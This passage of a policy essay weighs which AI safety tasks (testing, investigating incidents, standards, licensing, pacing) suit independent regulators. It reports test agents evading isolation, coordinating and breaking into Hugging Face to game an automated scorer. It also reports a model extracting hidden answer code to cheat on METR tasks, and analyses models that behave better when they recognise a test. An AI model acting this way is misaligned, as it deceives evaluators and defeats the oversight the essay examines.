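Even an evaluator whose funding is free of conflicts of interest can judge only what it is allowed to see. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw one while boasting about the other. They also want the access to cover unreleased models. Thomas's proposed statute would be more reliable because it would make access compulsory, but Congress would have to pass it first.

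Secrecy will be a bigger problem than it is at FINRA, whose examinations do not produce national-security secrets. A body with early access to every leading model would be a valuable target for spies, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. They want the levels fixed before the first sensitive finding, because officials tend to classify more when the limits are vague. Public ratings would show legislators that a model had done badly but not why, so they would have to trust the evaluators on the details.

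Foreign governments may not trust an American body that American companies pay for. Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the public would trust one that studied only the dangers that companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes the related complaint that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

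Nguyen and colleagues would give seats to allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect funding for assessments of privacy and other rights. These changes would broaden support for the body but also widen its mandate. Tucker's criteria count against having one unelected board both search for biological weapons risks and debate who should bear the costs of automation. A separate body for social effects, with its own objective, would address part of the complaint without making the safety body harder to monitor.

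Nguyen and colleagues' last objection is that no one can yet measure a frontier model's safety well enough to certify it with much confidence. They would instead certify companies' testing and monitoring procedures, and call early results provisional. An inspector can check a procedure more easily than a model's safety, but, as with the accord's deadlines, a company may follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

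Cato would address most of these problems by having several small bodies instead of one large one. A private cybersecurity evaluator might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biological one to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would define which models count as frontier and set minimum standards. Private bodies would test the models, and a public agency would make or promptly review any decision to stop a release.

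This division would give each evaluator a narrower mandate, following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to separate tasks that compete for attention. It also leaves the power to coerce with public authorities, which should reduce the constitutional risk. Its weakness is competition among evaluators. Cato hopes this will produce better tests, but acknowledges that companies might seek out the easiest evaluator. A minimum standard helps only if someone can tell when an evaluator has stopped meeting it. Some dangers also fall under more than one mandate. A model might deceive its testers in a cyber test or a biological one, and neither specialist body would clearly be responsible for the problem.

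### A market in regulators

Cato's plan resembles an older idea called regulatory markets. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that industry bodies, which have that knowledge, lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk society should accept. Gillian Hadfield was a law and economics scholar working with OpenAI at the time, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

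Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, as a number or a principle. For a bank's fraud-detection system, it might cap the share of fraudulent transactions that the system approves. Private companies apply for licences to regulate and must show that their methods achieve the outcome. The law requires every bank to hire a licensed regulator but lets it choose which one. Regulators compete by finding cheaper or better methods, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. The government checks their results and can withdraw a licence.

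This is close to Tucker's rule that legislators should choose the goal and officials the means, except that the officials work for private firms. It depends even more on an objective that outsiders can monitor. A bank will prefer a lenient regulator if leniency is cheaper, so the government's threat to withdraw the regulator's licence has to outweigh the regulator's wish to attract clients.

Suppose, for illustration, that leniency brings a private regulator an extra $10 million a year in fees, and that losing its licence would cost it $100 million. The threat of losing the licence then deters leniency only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 10 per cent a year. For fraud, that chance may be high, because the government can count bad transactions within months. But if the regulator's job is to prevent a catastrophe that lax regulation would cause once in 50 years, and the government waits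 for one to happen, the chance is only 2 per cent a year. A lenient regulator would then probably collect its extra fees for decades before it lost its licence.

Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets suit every circumstance, and the calculation suggests that they suit common, measurable harms better than rare disasters. The government could make regulatory markets more likely to work for frontier models by retesting a sample of the models that private regulators had approved, but it would then need some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without. It could also assign regulators to developers at random, which would remove the reward for leniency but also much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want.

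### New York, Illinois and California

States have more freedom than Congress to protect a regulator's leaders from being fired, because *Slaughter* covers only federal officials. Congress could still override state laws, and Google wants the federal government to lead on national security matters.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must write and publish safety protocols, and report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess the developers and publish annual reports, and the department charges them for its costs. Developers cannot replace the office with a more lenient one, so the act avoids the main fault of the rating agencies.

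The office answers to the head of the department, whom the governor appoints, so it is safe from the president but not from state politics. Legislators can question the office about its annual reports. If a developer fails to report or makes false statements, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can impose much larger fines under the EU's AI Act.

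Illinois's SB 315 relies on annual audits, which start in 2028. An audit can test whether a company's published account of its safety work is true, which New York's incident reports alone cannot do. But a developer may replace a model several times between audits. The start date also looks late, given that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. The audits' value will also depend on the standard used, because an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own plan can't tell whether the plan was adequate.

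OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that federal law build on the laws of New York and Illinois and on California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. California has since enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The registered auditors check whether systems comply with state law, so legislators set the standard for those audits.

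SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal close to a regulatory market. Under the original bill, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and developers would have had a defence against some injury lawsuits if a certifier had approved their model. That defence would have given companies a reason to buy certification, but also to choose the least demanding certifier.

AB 1405 addresses that danger by regulating the auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The state can use a register to see who is checking AI systems, and the standards give it grounds to object to a conflict of interest. But the standards cannot remove the conflict if a developer both chooses and pays its auditor. The state would have to check some of the auditors' work itself to learn whether they were too lenient.

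On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that included Hadfield. The group recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training and development as well as after release. The state would also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This would complete the division of labour in Hadfield and Clark's theory, in which a public body sets the goal and private ones check progress towards it.

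The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. A private auditor might measure whether a company had stayed under the cap. Setting the cap means weighing the risk of losing control against the benefits of faster progress. California would be making that decision for companies whose models people use worldwide.

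## Which AI safety tasks meet the conditions

Some proposals would have one body both audit companies' safety plans and cap how fast AI may improve itself, although these are very different jobs. The precedents differ from one another just as much. The table compares them on the points that matter under Tucker's criteria and the economic models.

| Body and task | What outsiders can measure | Who bears the cost | Competing goals | Insulation | Result |
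|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England: interest rates | Inflation, every month | Borrowers or savers, depending on the decision | Growth and jobs, ranked second | Strong, with a public override | Inflation averaged 2% until 2022, then peaked at 11.1% |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission: reactor safety | Estimated risk of core damage; graded faults | Utilities and their customers | Deployment, added in 2024 without a ranking | Strong until presidents could dismiss commissioners at will | One partial meltdown, in 1979; few new reactors |
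| Federal Aviation Administration: certifying aircraft | Crashes; inspection records | Manufacturers, airlines and passengers | Promoting aviation, a duty Congress reduced in 1996 | Weak | Missed the danger of the 737 MAX's software |
| National Transportation Safety Board: investigating accidents | Published evidence and reasoning | Nobody directly, because its advice is not binding | None | Separate by law, but a president has dismissed a member | Recipients adopt over 80% of its advice, sometimes decades late |
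| Minerals Management Service: offshore drilling | Spills; royalties collected | Oil companies, taxpayers and coastal areas | Leasing and revenue | None | Few spills until Deepwater Horizon in 2010 |
| AI Security Institute: testing models | Scores on repeated tests | Almost nobody, because it cannot delay a release | Its department's growth aims | None in law | Useful findings, but only with companies' permission |
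| EU AI Office: enforcing rules for models | Documents supplied; no settled measure of risk | Developers, most of them American | European competitiveness, unranked | None | First formal requests in August 2026 |

The seven bodies differ in too many ways to establish which difference mattered most. Still, the Bank of England and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have the clearest records, and outsiders can check much of what both do. They have little else in common, since the Bank's decisions affect everyone with a loan and the NTSB's are not binding. Legal insulation explains the seven records less well than outsiders' ability to check the work. The AI Security Institute has no such insulation, but it has published results that embarrassed companies it depends on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a lot of it, and critics still accused the agency of being both too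 strict and too lax.

### Investigating incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that no independent institution could have discovered the break-in, confirmed what had happened or required anyone to disclose it.

OpenAI then invited outsiders to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results of six days at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had worked out how to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.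 About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early accounts had said that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. Cotra said the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). A company that blames theft will guard its answers better, but this does little to stop agents that respond to an impossible task by trying to fool the scorer.

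The investigators also tested how complete their evidence was. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later a broader set of 1,196. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

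However, OpenAI had chosen the dates the investigators could study and agreed to only seven questions. The investigation did not cover whether the company's safeguards were adequate, whether its planned fixes would work, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, though the investigators say it made no important cuts beyond those they mention. They could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

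The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. The investigators caught several mistakes in the AI analysis and expect that they missed others.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They acknowledge that this influenced their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would worry less about losing future invitations. It could also choose its own questions. For example, it could ask what the agents were doing between the end of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery of it, which Tech Policy Press lists among the things the public still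 needs to know.

Of the five tasks, investigation comes closest to meeting Tucker's conditions, for much the same reasons as the NTSB's work does. Other experts can check the findings, and the findings do not settle who should pay for a remedy. A government that wants its companies to lead the world also faces a commitment problem, because it has a reason to play down their failures. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log every incident and submit the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

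On 18 November two members of Congress, one from each party, proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board could not regulate or assign legal blame, and that a majority of its members would have to vote to open an investigation. These limits resemble the NTSB's, but the board would sit inside the federal cybersecurity agency, which also works with the companies the board might investigate. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a new federal agency for such investigations, according to Common Dreams.

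Congress would also have to decide what counts as an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, covers harm that AI systems cause but not attacks on them. The July incident is hard to classify this way because it was a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that aviation and health care learn from near misses as well as accidents. An investigator that could act only after serious damage would miss most of that evidence.

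### Testing models

Testing produces numbers, which makes it look easy to monitor. But the failures that worry regulators most are rare, and tests are bad at measuring rare events. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers who see no failures can rule out any p that would have made such a clean record unlikely. To be 95 per cent confident, they set this chance equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values of p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the highest failure rate consistent with the record is:

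p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if a model completes n test runs without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, a thousand runs without a failure rule out rates above 0.3 per cent. Ten rule out only rates above 26 per cent (the rule gives 30, because it is rough for so few runs). To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if they see one failure.

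A regulator could probably get enough computing power for 30,000 attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. Each attempt uses up to 100 million tokens, so the full set would use up to 3 trillion. That would take about five days at 400 million tokens a minute, the fastest rate OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. Judging whether each run contained a failure would be harder, given how much trouble the investigators had with about 1,300 transcripts. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is also a modest standard for a popular product, because a model that carried out a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day.

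The rule of three also assumes the runs are independent. The runs at OpenAI were not, because agents in supposedly separate runs were teaching one another to cheat. A tester who counted 1,200 such runs as 1,200 independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

A further assumption is that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 ordinary tasks but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95 tests out of 100. It would then fail only about 1 test in 20,000. Testers would have about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 30,000 tests and declaring the model ten times safer than it is. If the model recognised every test, no number of tests would show how it behaves in ordinary use.

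Rost argues that even full access to a frontier model's weights and training records does not solve the problem of a model that changes its behaviour when it detects a test. This problem differs from ordinary secrecy. For example, American courts have used a commercial program to predict which defendants will reoffend, and its maker kept the method secret. A court could have fixed that by ordering disclosure, because the method was simple enough for any statistician to assess. Rost's claim about frontier models may prove too pessimistic if researchers learn to read a model's reasoning more reliably, but a regulator starting now could not count on that.

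Cheating causes a similar problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

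| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That judgment may well have been right, but a regulator that refused a licence on similar grounds would struggle to defend the decision in court.

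METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and told METR about it, because this suggested that the company would notice worse behaviour. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Inflation is easier to interpret, because a figure closer to the target is better news.

Testing is suitable for delegation if the objective concerns the quality of the tests. A mandate to find dangerous capabilities and report how uncertain the findings are would be easier to monitor than a mandate to ensure that models are safe, which would be impossible to monitor. Monitoring would be especially easy if the testers published predictions about what each model could do and compared them with what users discovered after release. The Bank of England evaluates its forecasts in much the same way.

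Testers would also need a legal right of access. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR says this review was meant to protect trade secrets and did not change the report's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information, so METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

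### Setting standards

A standards body might have to specify how to run a test and report the results, or decide how much risk the public should accept. In 1983 a report by America's National Research Council, mainly about hazardous chemicals, distinguished risk assessment from risk management. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the council wrote that assessment should only describe the risk as accurately as possible, while management involves value judgements about which costs are worth paying. Mixing the two can distort the risk estimates and make people distrust them.

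The council did not recommend separate staff, because assessors and managers need to talk to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate them for advanced AI, where rivalry between countries could lead people to underestimate the risk.

Technical standards fit Tucker's conditions well, and AI needs them. Nguyen and colleagues complain that test results are reported without their uncertainty, and that a certificate may no longer apply once a company updates its model. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared companies' own policies in 2025, only xAI had specified the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and it had not decided which scores would trigger a response. An independent body could fill such gaps while making few choices about who gains and who loses. Outsiders could judge its work by checking whether different laboratories following the same standard get the same result.

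How much risk to accept is a political choice. Suppose experts agree that one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that it will also speed up medical research. They can estimate both effects, but they can't determine from their expertise alone whether the research is worth the risk. Congress left a similar choice about reactors to the NRC's commissioners.

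Governments have accepted some responsibility for the decision. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe. A standards body can translate that limit into tests if legislators set it. Otherwise, the body will have to set the limit itself without admitting it, such as by choosing an easy or difficult test.

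### Licensing releases

A licensing law must first settle who must prove what. Anthropic's draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), officials could ask a judge to stop a model only if they could foresee a risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

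Legislators can understand this test, and it covers harms that almost everyone wants to prevent. But a model that hid its abilities well would pass the government's evaluations, and the government would lose its case. Baker Botts adds that no disclosed incident has caused harm on the scale the bill describes. Judges would have no previous cases to help them decide what was foreseeable.

Hastings-Woodhouse would require developers to make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is below an agreed limit. She compares this with nuclear regulation, in which designers estimate how often a reactor's core would melt. The NRC's commissioners thought such estimates too uncertain to use as a licensing standard, and estimates for AI would be much more uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that companies may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make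 a convincing safety case for them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A licensing body that applied her rule might therefore control the pace of development.

Licensing works better when reviewers understand the product. America's Food and Drug Administration, which Rost gives the top rating for accountability, had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Most had a single purpose, such as reading X-rays. None was based on generative AI, which a frontier regulator would have to assess from the start.

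Licensing also creates winners and losers before a regulator refuses any licence. Most schemes apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Belfield defends such thresholds because officials can know the amount of computing before training, but often can't tell what a model can do until afterwards. Only a few companies can afford frontier training, so small developers escape the paperwork and the large ones can easily pay for it. Small developers could lose this exemption if computing became cheaper and the threshold stayed the same. The public would bear more risk if someone found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing.

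A delay means that the developer loses early sales and customers can't use the model yet. Those customers include security teams that might have used it to repair their networks. People who run badly defended networks gain time to secure them, and competitors gain time to catch up, especially those in other countries. A 30-day review would use up half of a two-month lead but only about a twelfth of a one-year lead.

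Limits on open-weight models have the most uneven effects. They hurt developers who give their models away, researchers who need to examine a model's internals, and organisations such as hospitals that want to keep data on their own computers. They benefit companies that sell access to closed models, which gain customers, and potential victims of misuse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But a country that bans its own companies from releasing weights may not be able to stop its residents from downloading a Chinese model. If it can't, its developers lose business and the public gains little.

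Some politicians would use licensing to redistribute power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework under which AI companies would need a public charter and the largest would need Congress to approve it. They would have to recognise unions, put a union representative on the board and choose between owning AI systems and owning the infrastructure that runs them. Voters may want this, but a charter authority that found a company's models safe and its labour relations poor would have to make a political decision about whether to grant the charter. A company denied a charter could also claim that the safety findings were a pretext.

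Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) make a serious argument against a narrow mandate in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that AI companies depend on personal data, cloud computing and app stores, which Congress has never properly regulated, and that rules for a few frontier developers would not address these problems. They therefore want one expert agency to handle safety tests, competition and data protection. They are right that a safety licence cannot fix market power, but a separate competition regulator could address it without requiring one official to weigh a merger against a biological risk.

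Legislators could reasonably give an independent body the power to stop the release of any model that demonstrates an ability on a short list they have written into law. A general power to decide whether a model's benefits exceed its risks would fail Tucker's conditions.

### Controlling the pace of development

The commitment problem is most obvious in decisions about pace. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have before it develops more dangerous models. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, an early version implied that Anthropic would pause if its models became too capable for it to show that they were safe. By 2025 the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it.

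In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its situation resembles that of the government that promises low inflation and then faces an election. Anthropic made the promise when keeping it required no sacrifice, and withdrew it when a pause might have meant losing its position.

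Anthropic might reply that if one company paused alone, a less careful one could take the lead. If so, changing the policy could have been good for safety as well as for business. But the same concern makes voluntary pledges unreliable, since each company will stop only if it believes the others will. A regulator that could stop all of them at once would remove that problem within one country. The government would then have the same worry about foreign competitors, and pressure on the regulator would be strongest when a pause was most expensive.

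So there is a case for taking the decision away from ministers, but the task fails Tucker's other conditions. It is hard to say what a limit on self-improving AI would prohibit. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would cover a programmer who uses an AI agent to improve the software for training a new model, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Too broad a definition would ban much of ordinary software development, while too narrow a one would let a company avoid the limit by adding a human who approves every step without reading it.

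A halt would also greatly benefit some groups and harm others. It would preserve the existing ranking of companies and countries. Patients might wait longer for new drugs, while workers whose jobs AI threatens would have more time to prepare. No statutory formula could settle these conflicts in advance.

Voters also don't seem to have settled what they want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll from that month's midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The result shows that voters care about the subject but not that they agree, because someone worried about electricity bills, someone worried about losing control of AI and someone who wants more data centres could all give the same answer. A more useful survey would ask people to choose between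 specific risks and specific delays.

Elected politicians should therefore decide whether to slow development, but an independent body could check whether companies obey. Belfield describes a way to monitor data centres in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with training that the company has not declared. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. This check is a narrow technical task, and an inspector with a secure job would find it easier to report that a favoured national company had broken the rules.

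### Security and competitiveness

Safety and security have much more in common with each other than with competitiveness, though governments usually mention all three together. Safety testers and intelligence agencies both want to know whether a model can break into computer networks, and they can use the same tests. They also have the same reason to keep some of the results secret. Belfield reports that in 2024 no company could reliably protect its models from organised criminals, let alone a hostile state. Companies and safety testers may therefore need help from the intelligence services.

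Working with intelligence agencies reduces openness. Tucker's conditions require that outside experts be able to check test results, which they cannot do if officials classify them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a testing body could become an extension of the intelligence services without their legal safeguards. But if it kept its distance, the country might first learn of a dangerous capability from an adversary. The two bodies' aims can also conflict, since an intelligence agency that finds a model is good at hacking may want to use that ability, while a safety regulator would want to limit it. Joint testing is sensible, but the safety body should write its own conclusions.

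Competitiveness is different because it can be a direct reason to release a model that has failed a test. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to separate decisions about safety from decisions about competitiveness. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every mental task. Congress would create a board of technical experts to approve each larger training run and each use of a new model for research. The board would consider only technical safety. Others would decide what to do with AI's power and how to negotiate with rivals after a pause.

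She concedes in a footnote that the distinction is not sharp, since fear of falling behind could change how much risk the board's members tolerate without their noticing. The choice of members would also affect the board's decisions. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who had were more worried. A board chosen for its knowledge of such risks would probably be more cautious than one chosen for general expertise in AI, so whoever wrote the job description would influence its decisions.

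Belfield instead proposes an international AI agency with a dual mandate, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. The AI agency would set safeguards and monitor compliance, and also spread the benefits of AI to member countries.

Belfield's design may suit a treaty, but it is a poor model for a domestic licensing body. An international agency cannot force countries to join, but help with research and access to advanced chips would give them a reason to accept inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes a similar offer, now has 178 member countries. A national regulator can rely on the law to make companies comply, so it doesn't need to offer them anything, and a similar combination of support and oversight discredited the Atomic Energy Commission.

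In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests a middle option, a five-member commission that would sometimes have to consult the secretaries of defence and state. Consultation lets the secretaries explain the harm a delay would do without giving them the decision. Sunstein doubts that Congress can still protect the commissioners from dismissal, but thinks a president could publicly promise to respect their independence. Nobody could enforce that promise, and a president would have most reason to break it when a commission decision threatened America's lead.

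A clearer arrangement would rank the regulator's aims and let ministers publicly override its decisions. The law could require the regulator to stop any model that exceeded the limit set by legislators, and let it consider economic growth only when choosing among safe options. A minister who thought the national interest required releasing the model anyway could order the release in writing, with reasons, and put the order before the legislature. Britain's Treasury has a similar power over interest rates. The government would still make the final decision, but it could not blame the regulator or claim that the model had passed.

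The British version would need to change for AI. Parliament votes on a Treasury order only after it has taken effect, which works because the Bank can later reverse a bad interest rate decision. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so for open-weight models the legislature would have to approve the order before it took effect. An order that described the danger in full could also help an attacker. Ministers could instead publish the fact of the override and the estimated risk, and show the technical evidence to a committee of legislators with security clearance.

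In the United States, a president could avoid the procedure by replacing the regulator, but the successor would still have to explain why a model that had recently exceeded the limit was now within it. The government gave no such explanation in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's newest models and lifted them within weeks, after what Ramzanali and Lenhart describe as informal negotiations.
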